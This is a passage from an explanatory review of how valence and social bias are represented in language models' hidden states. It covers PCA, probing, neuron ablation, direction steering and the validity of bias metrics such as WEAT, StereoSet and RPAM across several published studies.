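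Three components explained more than 70% of the variance in the words' positions on the 32 scales. PCA on the directions themselves is a harder test because it doesn't depend on which words the researchers chose. In that test, three components explained more than 45% of the variance in the 3-billion-parameter model and more than 33% in the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with about 9% expected for 32 unrelated directions.

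The first component separated good from bad, as it did in the human ratings and in Osgood's work. The second and third each matched their human counterparts less closely, though the three together spanned a similar space. Valence probably comes first partly because of the choice of scales, since some, such as *beautiful–ugly*, partly measure good and bad.

### Why PCA gives two answers

Valence is the first principal component in these studies, but in the VAST experiment, removing the top components made valence detectable. Both results are possible because the studies ran PCA on different sets of vectors.

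Suppose hidden states have three coordinates: a push towards common next words, pleasantness and arousal. We have two texts for each of four emotions, and the texts in each pair differ only in the first coordinate.

| Emotion | First text | Second text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | (10, 2, 1) | (−10, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |
| Contentment | (10, 2, −1) | (−10, 2, −1) | (0, 2, −1) |
| Anger | (10, −2, 1) | (−10, −2, 1) | (0, −2, 1) |
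| Gloom | (10, −2, −1) | (−10, −2, −1) | (0, −2, −1) |

Over the eight texts, the variances of the three coordinates are 100, 4 and 1. The first component is the push, which explains 95% of the variance and has no correlation with pleasantness. Averaging the same hidden states within each emotion cancels the push, so the variances over the four averages are 0, 4 and 1. The first component is then pleasantness, which explains 80% of the variance.

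In real texts, the pushes don't cancel exactly. If each push is +10 or −10 at random, the average push over *n* texts has a variance of about 100/*n*, which is smaller than the variance of pleasantness only when *n* is more than 25. The nine-story method similarly did better with more texts. Its AUC for film reviews was .74 with one paraphrase per story and about .83 with 15 or more.

Subtracting the vector for *bad* from the vector for *good* similarly removes most of what the two words share, including any large constant coordinate. A dominant direction can still remain if pleasant and unpleasant words have systematically different values along it.

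Valence can therefore be the first component of a set of emotion vectors without being one of the main ways the model's hidden states vary. In the example, pleasantness accounts for 80% of the variance between the emotions but less than 4% of the variance between the texts. Deleting the top component would remove valence if that component was computed from the emotion averages, but would make it more prominent if it was computed from the texts.

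The example is deliberately extreme, and high-variance directions sometimes carry meaning even when the vectors are not averages or contrasts. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, projected 301 words onto 28 scales, using token vectors from the layer-0 lookup tables of three sizes of Gemma 3. The projections correlated with human ratings at .3 to .7. Whitening the vectors reduced these correlations by about 20% on average.

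Whitening harmed the lookup table, but in GPT-2's top layer it greatly improved agreement with human judgments of word similarity. Kozlowski and colleagues think it harms the lookup table because related qualities such as *kind* and *good* share high-variance directions, which whitening shrinks. Their result is evidence against treating high variance as noise in every layer. It doesn't conflict with VAST's result for the top layer, which has its own very large coordinates.

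### What a successful probe shows

A **probe** is a classifier or regression trained to read a property from hidden states. If a probe works on new words, the hidden states contain information about valence that a simple weighted sum can extract, but the model may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the output changes, as several of these studies also did.

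A probe's direction also may not be the only one that carries the property. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* removed its valence direction from the hidden states of Qwen3-4B and trained a new sentiment classifier on what was left. The AUC fell only from .909 to .907. This drop was larger than the drop from removing random directions, so the valence direction did carry sentiment, but other directions carried nearly all of the same information.

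The direction may also carry more than valence. The same paper built directions for 20 concepts, including sarcasm, fear and urgency. On average, a direction separated the two extremes of its own concept with an AUC of .97 and those of the other concepts with an AUC of .83. The second figure is somewhat inflated because each direction could be reversed if that worked better, but the directions clearly overlap. A group's unpleasant score on a valence direction might therefore partly reflect something related, such as danger or illness.

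To find out how much a learned direction *u* overlaps with the dominant directions, researchers could calculate the share of its squared length that lies along the top *k* principal components:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}(u_i^{\top}u)^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

Here *u*₁ to *u*ₖ are the components, each of length 1. For eight components out of 768, a random direction would have an overlap of about 1%. If the top component has a variance of 10,000 and every other direction has a variance of 1, even a 1% overlap with the top component produces 99% of the variance in the projection. A valence direction that works on uncorrected top-layer states must therefore either avoid the largest components almost completely or use valence information in them.

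Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues report how well their direction predicts ratings, but not how its weights are spread over the high-magnitude neurons. Sofroniew and colleagues come closer to testing for overlap. They ran PCA on hidden states from emotionally neutral text and removed the top components, which together explained half of the variance, from their emotion vectors. This reduced some of the fluctuation from token to token but did not change their main findings.

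Removing components from the measuring direction changes a projection in the same way as removing them from the hidden states, so this is close to nullification. Components fitted to neutral text are also less likely to contain valence than components fitted to a valence lexicon. The result suggests that the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 lie mostly outside the dominant directions of ordinary text, and that those directions mainly add noise. But it comes from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, so we can't infer from it what the large coordinates in GPT-2's top layer contain.

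## Does removing components or neurons change what a model says?

Wolfe and Caliskan removed eight components only from copies of GPT-2's vectors, so the model would have completed any prompt as before. Their result is about measuring bias and is not direct evidence about biased text.

To test whether a component affects the output, researchers have to change the hidden state while the model runs. **Ablation** sets part of the model's internal state to zero, such as a neuron's activation or the hidden state's position along a direction. **Steering** moves the hidden state along a chosen direction, usually by adding a vector. The arithmetic can be the same as in nullification, but the rest of the model then works with the edited state.

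Suppose the last hidden state is (10, 1), where the first coordinate raises the scores of common words and the second represents valence, or pleasantness. The unembedding matrix has the row (0.5, 0) for *the* and (0, 1) for *lovely*, so *the* scores 5, *lovely* scores 1, and the model predicts *the*. Setting the first coordinate to zero in a copy of the hidden state gives (0, 1), which may be a better vector for measuring valence, but the model still predicts *the* because its own hidden state hasn't changed. Making the same edit inside the model lowers the score of *the* to 0, so the model predicts *lovely*.

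### Neurons chosen for their link to stereotypes

Most ablation studies of bias choose neurons that respond to stereotypes, regardless of the neurons' magnitude. A common test is StereoSet, in which each example has a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an irrelevant option, such as *dirty*, *clean* and *paper* in a sentence about an ethnic group. The stereotype score is the percentage of examples in which the model gives the stereotypical option a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one, so 50 means no overall preference. A separate language modelling score, ideally 100, measures how often the model gives a meaningful option a higher probability than the irrelevant one.

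D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, first scored individual neurons in GPT-2 by dividing each neuron's activation on the stereotypical word by its activation on each of the other two words and averaging the ratios. Some ratios exceeded 700,000. D'Souza then took the 100 highest-scoring neurons in each of three parts of the model and zeroed them one neuron at a time. The stereotypical word became less likely by an average of 0.03% or less, and 41% to 51% of the ablations made it more likely.

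A ratio is a poor way to choose neurons because it becomes very large whenever the denominator is close to zero. The method may therefore have mostly found neurons that were nearly inactive on one of the comparison words.

D'Souza's second method, which worked better, trained a classifier to tell stereotypical sentences from anti-stereotypical ones using the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The classifier was right about 73% of the time for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. D'Souza then estimated how much each head contributed to the classifier's predictions, and did the same for individual neurons within the top tenth of heads. Removing about 5% of the neurons reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

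Zeroing about 400 of these neurons in the running model had almost no effect on the stereotype score or the language modelling score. The stereotype score fell from 55.97 to 55.85 in GPT-2, a net change of about five examples out of 4,229, and from 58.22 to 57.68 in Llama.

D'Souza attributes this to many neurons carrying the same information. A classifier trained on GPT-2's layer-0 vectors also reached 73%, so the information was there before any attention step, and later layers could still use it. It is also possible that the 400 neurons mattered to this particular classifier but not much to the model.

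Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, found much larger effects in GPT-2 large (774 million parameters). They averaged its last-layer hidden states over 2,000 sentences about people in stereotypically male professions, and fed the average into the model as if it were a word. They then switched off feed-forward neurons one at a time and measured how much more this changed the probabilities of words such as *he* and *father* than those of *she* and *mother*. They labelled the neurons with the largest difference "male", and found "female" neurons in the same way.

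The ablated model was tested on 561 pairs of sentences about Indian stereotypes and on predicting the gender of people described in short biographies.

| Neurons zeroed | Prefers stereotypical sentence | Correct on men's biographies | Correct on women's biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| 1 male | 55.4% | 69.2% | 98.6% |
| 11 male | 50.3% | 5.0% | 99.2% |
| 1 female | 57.0% | 97.6% | 13.9% |
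| 11 female | 50.1% | 96.5% | 2.9% |

Kavuri and colleagues conclude that the ablation neutralizes the bias, but with 11 male neurons turned off, the model hardly ever predicted that a biography was about a man. The stereotype test didn't detect this extreme skew. A score of 50% on that test can also mean that the model no longer distinguishes the two sentences. The researchers didn't compare the bias results with the effects of turning off random neurons, but general damage is unlikely to explain everything, because turning off male and female neurons had opposite effects.

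*The Devil is in the Neurons* (2024) shows why a stereotype score needs a second measure. Suppressing neurons chosen by one method lowered RoBERTa's stereotype score to 53.82, but it also lowered the model's language modelling score from 91.70 to 30.61, which is worse than the score of about 50 that guessing would give.

Large coordinates can also distort a cosine-based test used to choose which parts of a model to remove. In *Bias A-head?*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023) estimated how much each attention head contributes to the score on a sentence version of WEAT, and reported that masking a few heads lowers measured bias with little harm to language modelling. GPT-2 scored 0.351 and BERT 1.35, and they concluded that GPT-2 has fewer biased heads. But they used uncorrected top-layer vectors, so the large coordinates may have hidden some of the association in GPT-2.

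### The missing test of large coordinates

No published study seems to have ablated outlier dimensions and then measured bias in a model's output. Macocco, Kovaleva, Puccetti and their colleagues ablated these dimensions but measured prediction accuracy and performance on general language tasks.

The closest result is a baseline in *NEAT*. Kavuri and colleagues switched off the ten feed-forward neurons with the largest activations and had the model complete a few hateful sentences. The average probability of the correct last token was 0.007, compared with 0.987 when they instead switched off the ten with the largest output weights. The high-activation neurons matter to the output, but they are feed-forward neurons, not coordinates of the hidden state, and the test doesn't compare social groups.

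The frequent-token account does suggest what the missing experiment would find. If two words could come next in the same sentence, the difference between their log-probabilities is the difference between their logits, which splits between the outlier dimensions *O* and the rest just as a single logit does:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{dirty})}{P(\text{clean})}=\sum_{i\in O}(U_{\text{dirty},i}-U_{\text{clean},i})\,h_i+\sum_{i\notin O}(U_{\text{dirty},i}-U_{\text{clean},i})\,h_i$$

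If the outlier dimensions only make common words more likely, the first sum is close to zero for two equally common words, and ablating these dimensions in the last layer would barely change the stereotype score. But *clean* is more common than *dirty*, so the ablation could make *dirty* relatively more likely for every group, which would raise the stereotype score for a reason unrelated to stereotypes. Researchers would need to match word pairs for frequency, compare the results with ablating random coordinates, and check language quality.

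### Removing a gender direction

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, changed a direction in the models' hidden states instead of single neurons. They asked eight chat and instruction-tuned models which gender a sentence described, and scored each answer as the probability of female words minus the probability of male words. To get a gender direction, they averaged the hidden states for prompts with female-leaning scores, giving stronger scores more weight, and did the same for male-leaning scores. They measured both averages relative to neutral prompts, scaled them to the same length and subtracted one from the other.

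They then changed the hidden state *h* at one layer while the model was running:

$$h'=h+\lambda\,\frac{v^{\top}h}{v^{\top}v}\,v$$

Here *v* is the gender direction. With λ = −1, the edit sets the state's coordinate along *v* to zero, as nullification does for each component it removes. With λ = −2, it flips the sign of that coordinate, so if *v* is (1, 0), the state (3, 1) becomes (−3, 1).

The table shows the typical size of the lean towards either gender, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum). The standard method subtracts one group's average hidden state from the other's, without using weights or neutral prompts.

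| Model | Before | Standard direction removed | Weighted direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

Removing a single direction therefore changed the output a lot, unlike removing D'Souza's 400 neurons. One reason may be that a direction can combine small contributions from every coordinate.

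It is less clear whether the edit reduced bias in the ordinary sense. Cyberey and colleagues removed explicit gender words from only half of the sentences. In the other half, a model that correctly identified a woman received a high "bias" score, so some of the reduction came from the models getting worse at recognizing gender. The study also compared two gender directions without testing a random direction as a control.

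They tested two other tasks on Qwen-1.8B, the smallest model. In one, the model filled in a pronoun, and its projections onto the gender direction predicted its choices well (a correlation of .82). But most of these projections were shifted towards the female side, and removing the direction worked properly only after they subtracted an average hidden state computed from some of the new task's examples. In the other task, the model named jobs for people with male, female or neutral names. After a similar correction, removing the direction narrowed the gap between male and female names for most of the job titles with the largest gaps.

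### Changing valence without changing the text

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether a valence direction affects a model's choices. A model wrote several short passages about its "experience" in each of two meaningless places, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and then chose one to continue in. The researchers steered the model towards positive or negative valence during the passages about one zone and switched the steering off before the choice.

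Steering changes the passages, and the model can read them when it chooses. To rule out this explanation, Berg and Kaiser had the model write all the passages without steering and then process the same text again, with steering only on the parts about one zone. As a transformer reads, it stores information about each token for later attention steps, in what engineers call the key-value cache. The visible text was identical in every condition, and only this stored information differed. They measured the choice as

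$$m=\log P(\text{steered zone})-\log P(\text{other zone})$$

and subtracted the value of *m* for the same text without steering. In OLMo-2-32B, the difference rose steadily as the steering went from negative to positive. Five of seven models showed a robust effect. When the question asked which zone to avoid, the effect reversed in those models, so steering did not simply make a zone's name more likely.

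Berg and Kaiser used stronger controls than the gender study did. They steered along 24 random directions with the same strength, and along directions for indoor/outdoor, large/small and fast/slow. When they combined the results of the two questions, valence had a larger effect than the strongest random direction in all seven models, though in one model this result came only from the question about avoiding a zone. In the five models with a robust effect, valence also had a larger effect than the other three concepts.

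To make the valence vector, they subtracted the average hidden state of unpleasant passages from that of pleasant ones, then removed the top ten principal components of 96 neutral passages, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did with their emotion vectors. The resulting vector changed the models' choices even though it had no component along the dominant directions, the ten in which neutral passages varied most. This fits the masking view. But they didn't steer with the removed part in the main experiments, so the dominant directions might affect the choices too.

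The result may not apply to GPT-2. Berg and Kaiser compared versions of OLMo-2-32B from different stages of training and found almost no effect in the base model, which had only learned to predict text. Most of the effect appeared during direct preference optimization, a later stage that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers and that GPT-2 never went through. The valence direction was almost the same throughout, so the base model already represented valence but hardly used it in this choice.

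The test is also weak evidence about attitudes to social groups. The effect was about as large when the passages described visits by a person called Maya rather than by the model. Berg and Kaiser think the model mostly treats valence as a property of the zone.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, tested three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on more ordinary sentences, grouped into sets with a good, a bad and a neutral version. One set described being accepted by a PhD programme, being rejected by it, and receiving an email about it. In 69% to 85% of the sets, good news shifted the next-word predictions towards words such as *congratulations* and bad news shifted them the other way. Adding a good-news direction to the hidden states of unrelated neutral prompts also made positive words more likely.

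Venkatesh also copied hidden states from one version into another, layer by layer, and concluded that models process bad news in early layers and good news in later ones. This conclusion is less convincing because of how the study chooses the key layer, which it defines as the one where copying changes the score most. If that means the highest signed change, then for bad news, which lowers the score, the study would pick a layer where copying has little effect.

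### Readable layers and influential layers

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) compares where in a model researchers can best read stereotype information with where that information most affects the answer. It uses questions, in four languages, that come with a context contradicting a stereotype. In one, a grandson struggles with a phone app while his grandfather gives him advice, and the question is who was uncomfortable with the phone.

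Researchers trained a probe at each layer of three models to tell whether a question was followed by the correct answer or the stereotypical one. They also estimated how much the model's preference between answers would change if a layer's hidden state were replaced with the state from a related input. The probes worked best in the middle layers, but the estimated influence peaked in the final layer, which was 36% to 53% of the model's depth further on.

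Some of this gap may come from the design. The final hidden state leads directly to the output, so its high influence is not surprising. The stereotypical answer was also always wrong, so the probes may have partly detected wrong answers. Still, the gap is a reason not to infer a layer's effect on the output from how well a probe performs on it. GPT-2's layer 8 gave clearer valence scores than its top layer, but that doesn't mean layer 8 contributes more to biased text.

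Tumurchuluun and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of many features. Removing one stereotype-linked feature sometimes lowered measured bias and sometimes raised it. No feature they tested had consistent effects across social categories such as age and gender.

### Do bias scores predict behaviour?

A WEAT score, even a corrected one, is useful for assessing a model only if it predicts what the model does. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this with word2vec and fastText vectors in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made many versions of the vectors with different amounts of bias, either by changing the balance of the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. They then trained systems on each version to detect hate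 speech or to work out who a pronoun refers to, and compared the WEAT scores with how much each system's accuracy differed between groups.

No relationship with WEAT scores held across all conditions. For pronouns, the correlation was moderate and positive for word2vec vectors, but there was none for fastText vectors. For English hate speech, one accuracy measure rose with WEAT scores when the researchers moved the vectors directly, but fell as WEAT scores rose when they changed the training text. In Spanish, neither gender bias nor bias against migrants was consistently related to WEAT scores.

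Large coordinates can't easily explain this failure, because fastText is closely related to word2vec, where similarity doesn't depend mostly on a few coordinates. Removing top components might make a WEAT score more accurate without making it predict behaviour any better.

The choice of words explains some of the disagreement. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the application tests. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed weak or absent for hate speech. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun system's accuracy score differed by about 0.1. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) used a different bias measure and found that a strong correlation with behaviour disappeared (r² = .025) when the measure and the behavioural test used different datasets.

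In newer models, a strong association doesn't necessarily lead to biased decisions either. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) asked eight current models to estimate social status from Chilean surnames and, separately, to score applicants with identical qualifications for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. Gemini 3.6 Flash put the probability of high status 62 percentage points higher for surnames associated with the elite than for common surnames, but its decisions hardly differed between the two groups.

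Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was .201. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.6 to .8. Nearly all the decision effects were also close to zero, leaving little variation to predict. The individual models are better evidence than the correlation. But the associations came from direct questions, so the study doesn't test scores based on hidden states.

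### RPAM and its validation

Hodel and colleagues argue that their measure based on next-word probabilities, the Relative Probability Association Metric (RPAM), can predict output. For a target word *t* and an attribute word *v*, it is

$$p(v,t)=\frac{e^{z(v,t)}}{\sum_{c\in C}e^{z(c,t)}}$$

Here *z* is the score the model gives *v* as the next word after a prompt containing *t*, and *C* is the set of all attribute words in the test. If *love* has a probability of 0.0006 after *tulip* and *grief* has 0.0002, RPAM gives them values of 0.75 and 0.25. These values would not change if both words were ten times less likely after another target. RPAM then uses the values in place of cosines in the WEAT formula.

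Hodel and colleagues tested whether RPAM predicts output by comparing its valence scores with answers from the same models. They also compared the answers with human ratings or labels. They measured agreement with a rank correlation for word ratings and with F1 for classifications, where guessing would give .5.

| Model | What it had to do | Items | Agreement of RPAM with output | Agreement of people with output |
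|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Rate words in Bellezza's lexicon | 398 | .73 | .89 |
| Mistral-7B | Classify film-review phrases | 804 | .74 | .93 |
| GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuned on film reviews | Classify film-review phrases | 856 | .92 | .92 |

These are strong relationships, but human judgments predicted the two Mistral models' answers better than RPAM did. RPAM and the answers could agree because both reflect the ordinary meaning of the words. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, RPAM's correlation with the human ratings was about .70. Controlling for those ratings reduces the correlation between RPAM and the model's own ratings from .73 to roughly .3, so RPAM seems to capture something specific to the model, but much less than the original correlation suggests.

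The validation also doesn't cover biased output. Hodel and colleagues compared RPAM with generated answers only for the pleasantness of words and the sentiment of film reviews. They used the same words and phrases for both measurements. This raised correlations in the earlier studies of static vectors, and the results may not carry over to new material.

A model's apparent gender bias can depend on the prompt used to detect it. Hodel and colleagues show this with two prompts and the two Mistral models. Mistral-7B-Instruct seemed unbiased with the first prompt and biased with the second, while Mistral-7B showed the reverse. A bias score that predicts the answers to one prompt could therefore fail on another.
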